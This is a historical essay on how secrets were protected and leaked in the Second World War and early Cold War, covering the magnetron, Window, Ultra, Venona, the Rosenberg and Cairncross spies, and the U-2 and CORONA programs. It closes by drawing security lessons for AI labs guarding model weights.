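The Germans understood the magnetron within weeks but struggled to manufacture it. In July 1943 the main supplier was making ten a week. Around September bombing destroyed the plant, and in December Telefunken could deliver only five a month. The program was also short of magnets, test equipment and the crystals that detected the signals. Bauer blames bombing and a shortage of engineers rather than a lack of technical understanding. The British designers' estimate of two years was therefore about right, but a country with intact factories might have needed much less time.

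The detector, called Naxos, was easier to build than a radar because it only had to receive signals. It showed the direction of an H2S signal but not the distance. According to an October 1943 report to the committee, a Naxos on Telefunken's test tower had picked up bombers 110 to 125 miles away. British crews usually switched on H2S soon after takeoff. Bournemouth University's *Radar Recollections* says this let the Germans predict the likely target and get their fighters into the air in time.

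When the British learned about Naxos in spring 1944, some officers wanted to abandon H2S. An RAF study found that losses had fallen from 4% to 2% of flights since Naxos appeared. This weakened the case for giving up H2S, though it did not prove that Naxos was harmless, because during the same period bombers had received a new display that warned of nearby aircraft. In July 1944 the RAF's chief signals officer recommended leaving the sets off until bombers were within 40 miles of enemy territory, which would keep most of the benefit while giving the Germans less warning.

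Waiting to use the magnetron also did harm. In *My paper on the story of the magnetron*, an interview recorded in 2007, the physicist Lovell estimated that secrecy had delayed its use by six months. He thought the delay mattered little to Bomber Command but had led to the loss of nearly a million tons of merchant shipping, because Coastal Command could have attacked submarines more effectively. He admitted that this was "just calculation", and he had been on one side of the argument. Production was also late. Churchill had demanded 200 H2S sets by mid-October 1942, but the team had equipped only 24 bombers by January. Still, Lovell's complaint is persuasive for Coastal Command, which had the most to gain from early use and the least risk of having a magnetron captured.

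The Allies kept their lead partly by moving to still shorter waves, but the Germans captured those sets as well. By March 1944 Telefunken had almost finished rebuilding one that used three-centimeter waves.

### Window

Window was the British code name for strips of foil or metal-coated paper that aircraft dropped to blind radar. A strip reflects radio waves best when it is about half as long as the wave. The German Würzburg radar, which aimed anti-aircraft guns and helped guide night fighters, used waves about 54 centimeters long, so strips of about 27 centimeters worked well against it. A cloud of them produced a large, blurred echo that hid the bombers.

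The British knew the German Würzburg radar unusually well because their paratroopers had raided a site at Bruneval on the French coast in February 1942 and carried off the main parts of one, along with a German operator. The raid exposed a weakness in German radars, which was that each kept to a single frequency. Alarmed by the raid, the Germans made the frequencies adjustable. The British feared a similar raid and moved their own radar researchers inland from the south coast.

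Window, the metal strips that aircraft dropped to confuse radar, could not stay secret after its first use, because the strips fell to the ground where anyone could measure them. Britain had working strips in 1942 but held them back for fear that Germany would use them against British radar. German engineers had already tested the same idea, which they called Düppel, and their commanders had held it back for the same reason.

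The RAF first used Window on the night of 24 July 1943, against Hamburg. It lost 12 of 791 bombers, or 1.5%. At the 4% loss rate of early 1943, it would have lost about 32. One raid is too few to measure the effect precisely, but Window clearly confused the defenses. Price (1985), in *The Evolution of Electronic Warfare Equipment and Techniques in the USA*, records that German bombers later dropped Düppel and Germany modified its radars to cope with the strips.

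Britain had a better reason than secrecy to delay using the strips. As long as neither side used them, British defenses could still detect German bombers, and German commanders might have stopped holding back as soon as Britain did. By mid-1943 retaliation was less dangerous because Germany had fewer bombers to send against Britain, and Britain had more short-wavelength radars, which were less affected by strips cut for older sets. But Britain could have judged the risk more accurately, and perhaps acted sooner, if it had known that Germany already had the idea.

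### The proximity fuze

A proximity fuze is a small radio device in the nose of a shell that sets off the explosive near a target. With it, gunners no longer needed a direct hit or an accurate timer, and a shell could be five to ten times as lethal.

The US Navy first used the proximity fuze in combat in January 1943, in the Pacific, where unexploded shells sank into the sea. For almost two years, Allied commanders barred its use over land where the enemy might recover a dud. They feared that Germany would copy it for use against dense formations of Allied bombers, or find a way to jam it. According to Price, the Americans tested jammers against shells with these fuzes late in the war.

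Commanders released the fuze for ground fighting in Europe in December 1944, when Germany attacked in the Ardennes and had little time left to copy it. The earlier restriction denied Allied artillery a valuable weapon for much of 1944, but it was easier to justify than a similar ban on H2S would have been. The fuze kept much of its value when used only over the sea, whereas H2S was useful to Bomber Command only over enemy territory.

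That same month, a Soviet intelligence officer in New York received a complete proximity fuze as a Christmas present.

### The Rosenberg group

The fuze came from Julius Rosenberg, an engineer who inspected military equipment for the US Army Signal Corps. He is better known for recruiting his brother-in-law, David Greenglass, to spy on the atomic bomb project, but his group passed far more material on conventional weapons. The New York Review of Books reports that Alexander Feklisov, his Soviet case officer, confirmed that Rosenberg stole the fuze from Emerson Radio, where he was the Army's inspector.

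Usdin (2005), in *Tracking Julius Rosenberg's Lesser Known Associates*, concentrates on two other engineers, Joel Barr and Alfred Sarant. They worked at Western Electric, a major supplier of military radar, and photographed documents in a Greenwich Village apartment. The group's known contributions were large:

- Barr and Sarant supplied more than 9,000 pages on over 100 weapons programs. These included the SCR-584, a short-wave radar designed at the MIT laboratory, and a computer that used radar readings to aim anti-aircraft guns.
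- William Perl, an aviation scientist, supplied thousands of documents from the government's aeronautical research agency.
- Morton Sobell passed on information from his employer, General Electric. He denied it for decades before admitting in 2008 that he had given the Soviets military secrets, according to the Nuclear Museum.

Usdin puts the group's total at more than 20,000 pages, plus a 12,000-page design manual for the P-80, the first US jet fighter to enter service. Together, that is about three times the roughly 10,000 pages that Soviet spies took from the bomb project. Some of these figures rely on Feklisov, who had reason to make his agents sound impressive. But decrypted Soviet cables support parts of his account, including the delivery of 17 drawings of an airborne radar.

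Barr and Sarant's fairly junior jobs gave them broader access than many senior scientists had. The military compartmentalized the design of a weapon among several institutions, but the engineers who worked out how to mass-produce it had to understand every component and how they all fitted together. A former supervisor told the FBI that Barr and his colleagues "had complete freedom of the plant". Their documents were also especially useful to a country that wanted to manufacture the weapons itself.

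The Soviet Union could not absorb much of this technology during the war, but in 1949 it began mass-producing replicas of the SCR-584. Usdin also credits the stolen radar, computer and fuze designs with helping Soviet forces shoot down an American U-2 spy plane in 1960. They may have helped, but it is hard to judge how much, because Soviet engineers had more than a decade before then to develop their own designs.

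### Nine years of missed warnings

Rosenberg and Barr began passing secrets in 1941. Investigators had identified both men as communists near the start, but the FBI did not uncover their group until 1950.

In spring 1941 the FBI gave the Army a file on Rosenberg. The Army tried to dismiss him, but he persuaded a review panel that he had no communist sympathies. The Signal Corps dismissed Barr in February 1942, but less than a month later he was working on secret airborne radar at Western Electric, which had not checked his claim that he had resigned. The FBI's New York office suspended its investigation of him that July without learning where he worked.

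In March 1944 the FBI obtained Communist Party records that named Rosenberg, Barr and Sarant. The Army took another 11 months to dismiss Rosenberg, and during that time he delivered the fuze. Emerson, the firm he had stolen it from, then hired him.

Barr lost his last American defense job in October 1947, after a new employer asked the FBI about his clearance. Agents interviewed two of his three personal references but not the third, Rosenberg. Usdin argues that the FBI and the Army treated communists as possible subversives and failed to imagine that they might be spies. This explains why officials often stopped at removing a suspect from a job and didn't ask what he had already taken or where he went next.

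The atomic investigation broke up the group in 1950, when Greenglass named Rosenberg. Barr had already left Paris when American officials went looking for him. Sarant evaded FBI surveillance and crossed into Mexico on 9 August, according to CIA's *The Brother*. The two men later ran a Soviet electronics laboratory under false names and helped found the country's microelectronics industry. The American public did not learn who they had become until Kuchment identified them in *The American Connection to Soviet Microelectronics* (1985).

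### Which patterns apply to deployed AI models

An AI lab can deploy a model without giving users the weights, because customers can send questions to the lab's own data centers. Flying H2S over Germany, by contrast, gave the Germans the radar itself. If the lab installs copies of the model on customers' computers or in military equipment, the weights could be captured too. That risk would be worse than it was for H2S, because stolen weights, unlike magnetrons, do not have to be manufactured.

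Rivals can learn from an AI model that people use, even if it never leaves the lab's data centers. They can see what it can do and train their own models on its answers, much as the Germans learned from H2S signals without another crash. The lab can limit who uses the model and how much, but then it loses some of the benefit of deploying it.

Window shows why an AI lab that withholds a capability shouldn't assume its rivals don't have it. Competing labs often work on the same problems and can make similar discoveries independently, as Anthropic and OpenAI did in work on encryption. Withholding a capability can still give defenders time to prepare, as it did in Britain.

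The Rosenberg group's methods would carry over most directly to AI labs. Engineers who make a model run cheaply and reliably for millions of users may need access to its weights and design details. A lab that vetted only its leading researchers would miss people in positions like Barr's.

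## Protecting the codebreakers' secret

Germany could have shut out Britain's codebreakers much faster than it copied the magnetron, by changing its ciphers. Wartime regulations for Ultra, which NSA has released, list four ways the enemy might learn of the codebreaking: a captured document, an intercepted message, a prisoner's remark and an "ill-considered action" based on the intelligence. Any of these might prompt the enemy to make changes that would "deprive us of knowledge of his operations on all fronts", so a general's careless use of Ultra in Africa could end the navy's intelligence in the Atlantic.

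### Rules for handling Ultra

In January 1940 Bletchley Park began solving the German air force's current settings for Enigma, an electrical cipher machine. Its wired wheels turned as the operator typed, so the same letter came out differently each time. The head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, was responsible for Bletchley Park. *Source Protection* (siginthistorian, 2022) says that he and the heads of military intelligence agreed to limit who saw the results and to disguise them as a spy's reports.

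These arrangements were too complicated, and recipients did not at first recognize how valuable the reports were. The fighting in Norway ended before the British had worked out how to get the intelligence to commanders. On 22 May 1940 Bletchley Park began reading the German air force's messages regularly, but France was a month from surrender and neither Britain nor France knew how to interpret so much material.

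Before sending the intelligence to the Middle East, officials decided that they would use only the most secure ciphers and that commanders could pass the material down only in orders that disguised it further. In 1941 the codeword Ultra replaced the pretense that a spy had supplied the reports. Full regulations took until June 1942 because the overseas commands needed enough freedom to use what they received.

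The full rules came 29 months after the first wartime solutions, longer than the Army took to build the bomb project's security organization. But Ultra's two main protections, restricted circulation and a false source, were in use almost from the start.

Extending the rules to the Americans took longer. A British-American agreement of June 1943, released by the U.S. Department of Defense (1943), allowed Ultra to reach field commanders only through special channels and under special security regulations. Joint regulations followed in February 1944. The Admiralty refused to be bound by them, although its own rules were the same, and the US Navy issued separate rules in April 1945.

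### From decrypt to attack

Special liaison units carried Ultra to commanders in the field. Frederick Winterbotham, an air force officer in MI6, set them up (Macfilos, 2021). Each unit worked beside a headquarters, received messages from Bletchley Park in its own ciphers and showed them only to officers on an approved list. In the US Army, specially assigned officers also advised commanders on using Ultra without endangering the source, according to an Army report on ibiblio.

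Commanders were supposed to act on Ultra only if the enemy could plausibly explain the action another way. If a decrypt gave the route of a supply ship bound for the German army in Africa, the British would first send a reconnaissance aircraft to "find" the ship, so that the Germans would blame the aircraft for the attack that followed. If no aircraft could fly, the rule was to leave the ship alone.

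### Inside Bletchley Park

Bletchley Park grew from a few hundred staff in 1939 to between 9,000 and 10,000 in 1945. New arrivals signed a declaration under the Official Secrets Act, which made disclosure a crime even after they had left. Managers divided the work among separate huts. Hut 6 broke army and air force Enigma messages, and Hut 3 translated them and wrote the reports. Hut 8 and Hut 4 did the same for naval messages. Staff were not supposed to discuss their work outside their section, and many machine operators never saw a decrypted message.

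Hut 7 housed punched-card machines that sorted and compared cipher messages. Ronald Whelan, who worked there, recalled that workmen repeatedly tore down its walls and added extensions, according to another post by siginthistorian (2022).

Few outsiders knew what the huts produced, but MI6's chief, Stewart Menzies, showed the place to people whose support he wanted. In January 1941 he took Alexander Cadogan, the top official at the Foreign Office, there for a day. Cadogan wrote in his diary, quoted in Richard Aldrich's history *GCHQ*, that he would have liked to stay a week.

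### Why Germany kept trusting Enigma

In late 1939 the Germans found proof, including decrypts of their own messages, that Poland had been reading Enigma for several years. *Der Fall WICHER*, Meyer's NSA article on the German investigations, explains why the Germans kept using the machine. The Polish officers they questioned were too senior to know how the method worked, and the young mathematicians who did know had escaped. The Germans later caught some Polish codebreakers near the Spanish border but did not realize who they were.

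German experts looked for weaknesses themselves and found that operators had been enciphering each message's starting position twice, which gave codebreakers a pattern to exploit. The Germans changed this procedure in 1940. They also increased the number of cables on the machine's plugboard, which swapped pairs of letters, from six to ten. This raised the number of possible arrangements from about 100 billion to about 150 trillion, so trying them all looked hopeless.

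The British guessed part of a message's text and used a machine called a bombe to work out what each Enigma wheel position would imply about the plugboard. If the implications contradicted one another, they could reject that wheel position along with all its plugboard arrangements, so they did not have to try every setting. German experts had concluded that an attack would need either a special machine or a long punched-card operation, and doubted that the Poles had managed it. An Allied prisoner in North Africa later mentioned a very large joint "park" of punched-card equipment, apparently a garbled reference to Bletchley Park, but nobody followed it up.

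The Allies did not always disguise how they had found their targets. In early August 1943 the German navy noticed that Allied forces had turned up at every recent rendezvous of its submarines. That month a German agent in Washington also reported that the Allies were reading orders to submarines. The navy preferred to blame radar and treason. Ratcliff, in *Search for Security*, faults its investigators for using flawed methods and dismissing fairly obvious signs. But radar was a believable explanation, since the Allies had sets that German submarines could not detect.

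The investigations cleared the machine, but the Germans remained wary. By 1944 they often behaved as if the Allies were reading Enigma, and they blamed stolen or betrayed settings. They divided their messages among many more settings and told users not to send secret orders by Enigma. Precautions could hurt Allied codebreaking even when they were based on a wrong diagnosis. A fourth wheel, added to the submarines' machines in 1942, shut the British out of those messages for most of the year. Meyer concludes that Allied success "hung by a thread" throughout the war.

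### A Soviet spy at Bletchley Park

John Cairncross, a Soviet agent since 1936, came to Bletchley Park as a German translator in 1942. What he passed on is in dispute. *The civil servant who spied for the Soviet Union for 15 years* (Markson, 2025) describes his confession to MI5, in which he said that he had written summaries of decrypts but had not handed over copies. His Soviet contact especially wanted German plans for the Eastern Front and paid him £100 for information about an attack on a Russian town.

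The U.S. Department of Defense (2015) released a note saying that Cairncross supplied actual decrypts from Tunny, a cipher machine used by senior German commanders. It concludes that the decrypts most likely helped the Soviets prepare for the German offensive at Kursk in July 1943. Spartacus Educational's *John Cairncross* cites a KGB archive count of 5,832 documents from him between 1941 and 1945. That total includes documents from his other jobs, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that he only wrote summaries, and he had reason to play down what he did.

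Britain kept its source despite Cairncross's leaks because the Soviet Union was also fighting Germany and had no wish to warn it. But Britain was unknowingly relying on Soviet discretion. The Germans might have learned that Enigma had been broken if a Soviet commander had used a decrypt carelessly, or if they had read a Soviet message that mentioned one.

MI5 first suspected Cairncross after finding a paper in his handwriting among the belongings of Guy Burgess, another Soviet agent, who had fled in 1951. Cairncross denied knowingly writing it for the Soviets and resigned from the civil service. He confessed in February 1964, about 22 years after he arrived at Bletchley Park. Britain never prosecuted him, partly because the confession was inadmissible. The National Archives released his MI5 files in January 2025.

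### The *Chicago Tribune* and Midway

The most dangerous public leak about codebreaking came from the US Navy. In spring 1942 its codebreakers read enough of the Japanese fleet's code to learn of a coming attack on Midway Island. On 31 May Admiral Chester Nimitz, the Pacific Fleet's commander, sent a secret message listing the Japanese ships. On 7 June, just after the American victory, the *Chicago Tribune* printed the same details under the headline "Navy Had Word of Jap Plan to Strike at Sea". Prados (2017) reports that the article repeated the message's mistakes.

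The reporter, Stanley Johnston, had been traveling home on a transport ship with survivors of the sunken carrier *Lexington*. The ship's radio staff did not normally decode messages like Nimitz's, but began decoding more of them after the *Lexington*'s officers came aboard. The officers discussed the message in their quarters, and Johnston said he had found the ships' names on a note left on a table. British rules for Ultra, completed that month, were meant to prevent this kind of casual circulation.

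President Roosevelt and the secretary of the navy wanted to punish the leak. William Mitchell, the prosecutor, found several obstacles:

- The Espionage Act required proof of intent to harm the United States, and it dealt with handing over documents rather than information.
- Johnston had never signed a promise to submit his articles to the censors, because the order requiring one had not reached Hawaii when he sailed.
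- The press code restricted reports on American and Allied ships but did not mention enemy ones.
- A jury might blame the Navy's own carelessness.
- A trial would draw attention to the codebreaking.

Mitchell and a senior Justice Department official advised against prosecution. The department dropped the espionage charge against Johnston but asked a grand jury to consider charging the newspaper with evading censorship. Admiral Ernest King, the head of the Navy, then refused to let intelligence officers testify, because he feared more publicity would alert Japan. The jurors never learned that codebreaking was at stake and refused to indict anyone.

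The attempt to prosecute probably increased the danger. Officials had asked Washington reporters not to mention the case, but it became national news after the attorney general announced the grand jury in August. Time reported that scores of people in Washington had a good idea what the secret was. Japan apparently did not connect the case to its codes. Luck and distance helped, since the FBI found that Japanese officials who sailed home on 18 June had only limited access to American news.

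### How Venona worked

On 1 February 1943 Gene Grabeel, until recently a schoolteacher, began sorting Soviet diplomatic telegrams at Arlington Hall, the US Army's codebreaking center in Virginia. The Army had been collecting them since 1939 without studying them. The program, later named Venona, was meant to read Soviet diplomatic messages, and nobody working on it knew that many of the telegrams came from spies.

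A Soviet clerk used a codebook to turn words into numbers, then added random digits from a "one-time pad". If the codebook gave 3856 and the pad 4719, the clerk added each column separately, without carrying, and sent 7565. A message encrypted with a pad page used only once is unbreakable, because the random digits could conceal any message, but the Soviet factory had printed some pages twice.

Suppose a second clerk used the same pad digits to encipher 2140, and sent 6859. Subtracting 6859 from the first message, again without carrying, gives 1716. This is also the difference between the original code numbers, 3856 and 2140, because the random digits cancel out. The codebreakers still had to find matching pages among thousands of telegrams and work out what the code numbers meant.

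According to NSA's *Venona Story* (2019), analysts found weaknesses in the Soviet trade messages in October 1943 and broke into the KGB's cipher the following year. Meredith Gardner, a linguist, began reading parts of KGB messages in 1946. On 20 December he broke one from 1944 that listed leading scientists on the atomic bomb project. The Army told the FBI in 1947. From late 1948, an FBI agent, Robert Lamphere, worked with Gardner to match code names to people, which led them to Klaus Fuchs, Ted Hall and others.

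The analysts could read 49% of the KGB's messages from New York to Moscow for 1944, but only 15% for 1943 and 1.8% for 1942.

### Weisband and Philby

The Soviet Union learned about Venona before the project had exposed any spies. Bill Weisband, a Russian-speaking Army officer, had handled a Soviet source in the California aircraft industry in 1941 and 1942. He came to Arlington Hall in late 1944 without the usual security check, because a colonel who had known him in the Mediterranean vouched for him. He was in the Russian section by early 1945, according to *Venona*, a declassified NSA history (Benson, 1995).

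Weisband was the section's best Russian speaker, which gave him a good excuse to see everyone's work. Colleagues remembered him as friendly and always wandering about. He asked the section head's secretary to show him anything interesting that crossed her desk. Gardner recalled Weisband looking over his shoulder while Gardner worked out the list of atomic scientists.

In 1948 the Soviet Union changed a series of military and other systems that American and British codebreakers had been reading or were about to read. Benson's history finds little doubt that Weisband played a part, but cannot definitely attribute any single change to him. A Navy study at the time found no clear evidence of a leak and considered the changes reasonable precautions. The changes may have had more than one cause, but Weisband's access would have allowed him to betray nearly all of this work.

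Venona eventually led to Weisband, who had betrayed it. Its decrypts identified another Soviet agent, who told the FBI about a Soviet source in California. In April 1950 that source named Weisband as an earlier contact, who had introduced himself with half of a torn photograph of the child actress Shirley Temple. The Army had found nothing against Weisband in a background check earlier that year, and two of the people it consulted were his friends.

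Weisband had been in the Russian section for about five years. He never confessed, and served a year in prison for contempt of court. The head of the section recalled that the codebreaking agency wanted to limit publicity and was glad Weisband kept quiet. The FBI never interviewed Gardner or several other colleagues who could have described what Weisband had seen.

Kim Philby, a Soviet agent, became MI6's representative in Washington in October 1949 and received Venona translations as part of his job. They showed him that investigators were closing in on Donald Maclean, a British diplomat who had spied in Washington. After a warning from Philby, Maclean fled in May 1951 with Guy Burgess, another Soviet spy. The CIA was not officially briefed on Venona until 1953, years after Moscow had learned of it. Philby came under suspicion in 1951 but did not make even a partial confession until January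 1963.

Betrayal did less harm to Venona than it would have done to Ultra. Ultra depended on a steady supply of new messages, which Germany could have cut off. Venona used old telegrams that the Americans already held, so the Soviets could only warn the people named in them. Analysts kept working on the same telegrams until 1980, and the US government made the program public in 1995.

### Why the public silence lasted

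In April 1945 Britain ordered everyone cleared for Ultra never to reveal it, hint at it, or write or lecture about it, according to The National Archives' *Instructions of 19 April 1945* (1945). The public learned little until 1974, when Winterbotham published a memoir, apparently with official permission. Some people who had kept the secret for 30 years were discontented, according to Macfilos, including the writer's father, who had worked with the special liaison units.

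The threat of prison helped keep thousands of people silent for three decades, but it probably does not explain their silence by itself. Most of them had wanted Germany defeated and believed that careless talk could get people killed. Staying silent was also easy for people who had seen only a fragment of the work. Their public silence does not show that Bletchley Park was free of spies, since Cairncross, who spied for the Soviet Union, kept quiet in public too.

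The Germans could not reveal the secret either. Senior German cryptographers still believed that nobody could break Enigma when American interrogators questioned them after the war.

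## Secret projects run by private contractors in the early Cold War

Bletchley Park's staff worked for the government, and most of them stayed only for the war. In the 1950s the CIA needed private companies to keep similar secrets in peacetime while doing other business. The first of these projects, the U-2 spy plane, flew about eight months after President Eisenhower approved it.

### Contractors before the U-2

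The bomb project had already depended on companies. Du Pont, a chemical firm, built and ran the plutonium plant at Hanford for its costs plus a fee of one dollar, and Union Carbide ran the gaseous diffusion plant at Oak Ridge. Thousands of suppliers supported them. According to FAS, the Army's security staff advised on how secret each contract should be, and its branch offices checked on the firms.

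A large contractor was hard to hide. When Du Pont began arranging housing for thousands of Hanford workers in spring 1943, nearby towns already resented the Army for taking land. Rumors spread and local newspapers criticized the project. Colonel Matthias and his staff had to speak at service clubs to calm people down.

Peacetime controls grew out of this system. *Greene v. McElroy* (1959), a U.S. Supreme Court ruling on an engineer who had lost his clearance, traces their development. Before the Second World War, the government made only sporadic attempts to control who worked in private defense plants. From 1946, the War Department required contractors to sign a secrecy agreement before they saw classified information, and to get its consent before giving an employee access to anything Secret or Top Secret. Today's facility clearance rules still rely on such agreements.

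### Eight months to build the U-2

Lockheed's designer Clarence "Kelly" Johnson first offered the light, unarmed jet to the Air Force, which turned it down. A panel of scientists under Edwin Land, the inventor of the Polaroid camera, wanted the CIA to fly it instead, because military flights over the Soviet Union might provoke a war. Eisenhower approved the plan on 24 November 1954.

The CIA's internal history of the aircraft (1992) shows how little the government had settled by then. On 2 December Allen Dulles, the agency's director, told his assistant Richard Bissell to attend a planning meeting at the Pentagon, but could not say which agency would run the project or who would pay. The Air Force officials there assumed that the CIA would handle security. They spent much of the meeting discussing how to divert jet engines from existing orders, since a separate contract might have revealed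 the project. When Bissell asked who would pay Lockheed for the airframes, nobody answered.

Dulles paid from a reserve fund for covert activities. By law he was the only federal official who could spend public money without vouchers, the records that auditors normally check. The CIA signed a preliminary contract on 22 December, about three weeks after Johnson's engineers started work. In February, before the formal contract was ready, Bissell mailed a check to Johnson's home to keep the work going. The National Security Archive puts the final price of 20 aircraft at $18,977,597, including a profit of $1.9 million. That was under budget and less than $1 million each.

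Johnson put the project in the Skunk Works, a closed workshop at Lockheed's plant in Burbank, California. He took engineers from other Lockheed projects without telling their supervisors why. The team grew from 25 engineers to 81 people. They worked within 50 feet of the assembly line and penciled changes onto the drawings, so they could fix most design problems in hours. Johnson wanted this arrangement for speed, but it also left fewer documents and people to monitor.

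The Skunk Works had earlier designed the P-80, the jet fighter whose manual the Rosenberg group stole. A closed workshop could protect a design only until the design left it. The U-2's design was less exposed because Lockheed built only a few of the planes, for a customer that wanted no publicity.

In Washington, Bissell gave his project staff their own contracting, finance, communications and security officers, so they did not need help from the rest of the CIA. The staffing plan of April 1955 had 357 positions: 92 for CIA employees, 109 for the Air Force and 156 for contractors' employees.

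That month Bissell, Johnson and an Air Force colonel flew over the Nevada desert in a small plane to look for a test site. They chose Groom Lake, a dry lake bed beside the government's nuclear test range. Relying on so few people was fast but risky. The pilot thought about landing on an old airstrip that looked paved but was ankle-deep in dust. Had he tried, according to the history, the plane would probably have tipped over and killed or injured the project's key figures.

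Lockheed delivered the first aircraft to the site on 25 July, wrapped in tarpaulins inside a cargo plane. It made its first planned flight on 4 August 1955.

The security organization took about five months to set up. On 29 April 1955 the Air Force and Navy formally agreed that the CIA had primary responsibility for the project's security, and by then the closed workshop and separate staff were in place. This was much faster than the Army had been on the bomb project, but the CIA was protecting a few hundred people rather than tens of thousands and already had an Office of Security.

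### Hiding the project from its suppliers

The Office of Security had to make many contracts untraceable to the CIA, decide which contractors' employees needed clearances, and arrange protection for each factory. According to the CIA history, this was costly and time-consuming.

Ordinary orders could reveal a lot about a secret project. Johnson asked the Kollman Instrument Company for altimeters that read up to 80,000 feet, but the company's instruments only went up to 45,000. The request aroused curiosity, so security officers quickly briefed a few Kollman officials and invented a cover story about experimental rocket planes.

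Ordinary jet fuel would have boiled away at the spy plane's high altitude, so Shell developed a special kerosene using petroleum by-products that normally went into Flit, its fly spray. Making several hundred thousand gallons in 1955 caused a nationwide shortage of Flit, but there is no sign that anyone connected the shortage with a spy plane.

The CIA took the opposite approach with the U-2's camera lenses, telling their designer, James Baker of Harvard, to work openly and leave the papers unclassified. Baker was also doing classified work for the Air Force and unclassified work for the Smithsonian Institution, so one more lens design looked like his usual work. Special precautions would have slowed him down and drawn attention. According to the history, this "hiding in the open" worked very well.

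The strictest rules covered the photographs. The CIA restricted access to them under a new system that often kept the agency's own analysts from using them.

### What the weather story concealed

In May 1956 the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics, NASA's civilian predecessor, announced that a new Lockheed plane, the U-2, would study high-altitude weather. Some flights did carry weather instruments, which made the cover story more believable.

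According to Drew Ex Machina's *The First Discoverer Missions* (2019), Soviet radar and fighters tracked the U-2 from its first flights over the Soviet Union in July 1956, although Land's panel had told Dulles that the plane would have "a good chance of avoiding detection". The Soviet government protested within a week, describing the routes but mistaking the plane for a twin-engine bomber.

Even so, the weather story suited both governments for a while, because Soviet leaders did not want to admit that they could not shoot the plane down. They may also have had inside information. In 1958 Pyotr Popov, a Soviet military intelligence officer secretly working for the CIA, reported hearing that Moscow had technical details of the aircraft. Nobody has publicly established whether a spy supplied them.

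On 1 May 1960 a Soviet missile brought down a U-2 deep inside the Soviet Union. American officials assumed that the pilot was dead, and NASA announced that a weather plane had gone missing after its pilot reported trouble with his oxygen over Turkey. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, at first said only that his forces had shot down a plane. On 7 May, after the Americans had committed to the weather story, he announced that he had the pilot, Francis Gary Powers, alive. The State Department admitted the truth the same day. Eisenhower soon accepted responsibility, and a summit in Paris collapsed.

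The cover story lasted four years, but for most of that time it depended on the Soviets staying silent. Once Khrushchev had the pilot and the wreckage, he could discredit it within a week.

### Canceling a satellite in public and restarting it in secret

Officials had expected to lose the U-2 and were already working on a replacement. Lockheed had been the main contractor for an Air Force reconnaissance satellite since 1956, but nobody expected that program to produce a working system before spring 1959. Eisenhower's advisers wanted one sooner, so they proposed splitting off the simplest version, which would drop its film back to Earth. They wanted to give it to Bissell and General Osmund Ritland, Bissell's former Air Force deputy on the U-2.

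Too many people knew about the Air Force program for the satellite to disappear, so on 28 February 1958 the Defense Department openly canceled the film-return version. The same directive allowed the Air Force to use the rockets for test flights that would, among other things, recover biological specimens to prepare for human spaceflight. The public knew these flights as Discoverer, which hid the CORONA program.

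The CIA's *CORONA Program History Volume II Governmental Activities* (1976) gives three reasons for the agency's involvement. The agency could use unorthodox contracting methods, could keep the program very secret, and wanted to steer the satellite toward its own intelligence needs.

In late March Bissell, Ritland and Lockheed's representatives met for three days at the Flamingo Motel in San Mateo, California, and agreed on the schedule, the launch site and the method of recovering the film. On 16 April, less than seven weeks after the public cancellation, the White House telephoned Bissell to confirm that the president had approved the plan. Bissell set up CORONA even faster than the U-2 because he used the same staff. He also funded CORONA through the U-2's accounts, since opening a new account would have raised questions inside the CIA.

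CORONA needed some real biomedical missions to make its cover convincing, and the Bureau of the Budget questioned why it should pay for them. The Defense Department agency that funded most of CORONA later canceled two of the three planned. Lockheed's costs also had to be moved from an open contract to a secret one. After months of these funding problems, Bissell wrote that he would "never again assume any responsibility" for a major program without reasonable control over its funding.

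Security measures were in place long before the satellite worked. The plan called for regular operation by about June 1959, but the early missions failed one after another. In August 1960, on the ninth attempt at photography, an Air Force plane caught a capsule of film in midair. During the failures, the Discoverer cover story explained to the public the rockets that anyone near the launch site could see.

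CORONA flew its last mission in May 1972, and the government kept it officially secret until February 1995. The Soviet government knew long before then that American satellites were photographing its territory, and it had its own photographic satellites from 1962. The secrecy was more useful for hiding how good the pictures were and which places they covered. Even so, a stray CORONA capsule came down in Venezuela in 1964, and farm workers found it before American officials did.

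### The clerk at TRW

This kind of security was later tested, once it had become routine, at TRW, an aerospace company in Redondo Beach, California, that built secret satellites for the CIA. In 1974 TRW hired Christopher Boyce, a 21-year-old college dropout whose father had been an FBI agent. Within months he was working in a locked vault used for coded messages between the company and the CIA.

Boyce had become disillusioned with the US government. In 1975 he and a childhood friend, the drug dealer Andrew Daulton Lee, began selling material from the vault, which Lee took to the Soviet embassy in Mexico City. It included cipher settings and information about Rhyolite, a satellite that intercepted signals from Soviet missile tests. As with Ultra, the leak could have cut off the intelligence, because the Soviets could encrypt the signals once they knew the US was intercepting them. The two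 men received roughly $70,000.

In January 1977 Mexican police arrested Lee outside the embassy because he was behaving suspiciously, and found microfilm on him of documents about a proposed satellite for communicating with secret agents. His arrest led the FBI to Boyce, who had already left TRW. No security officer had caught either man. Detection took a little under two years, which is short compared with the atomic spies, but it might have taken much longer if Lee had been more careful.

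Boyce had passed a background investigation. In 1985 he told a Senate subcommittee that the investigators had interviewed none of his friends, who would have revealed his hostility to the government and his drug use. He also described employees drinking in the vault and mixing cocktails in a machine meant to destroy code material. Boyce had reasons to blame others, but he did repeatedly carry secrets out of the building.

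The vault was compartmentalized in that few people could enter it, but its clerks, who were among the company's most junior employees, could see everything that passed through it. The administrators of an AI lab's computer systems may have similarly wide access.

### William Greene's clearance

Security rules could also exclude a contractor's employee on weak evidence. William Greene, an aeronautical engineer, joined the Engineering and Research Corporation in Maryland in 1937 and rose to general manager. He designed a rocket launcher for the Navy and held three clearances by 1950.

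In December 1951 a military board revoked Greene's security clearances because he had associated with communists and visited Soviet embassy officials during the 1940s. Greene said the communists were friends of his former wife, and company executives testified that he had gone to the embassy to sell their products. An appeal board restored his access to Secret work within weeks, but in April 1953 the secretary of the Navy barred him again without a hearing. The company had signed an agreement to keep out anyone the military named, so it had to comply, and it dismissed him. His pay fell from $18,000 a year to about $4,400 as a draftsman for an architectural firm.

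Greene got a hearing a year later. The government called no witnesses, and the board relied on reports from informants whom he could not identify or question. Board members asked his witnesses whether his house had been dirty and whether his former wife slept on a board. One charge was that he had attended a dinner given by an alleged communist front in 1947, which the U.S. Supreme Court noted several of its own members had also attended. Other charges were more serious. Greene had known Gregory Silvermaster, his former wife's superior at the Department of Agriculture, whom investigators had identified as a member of a Soviet spy ring, though this was not evidence that Greene had spied.

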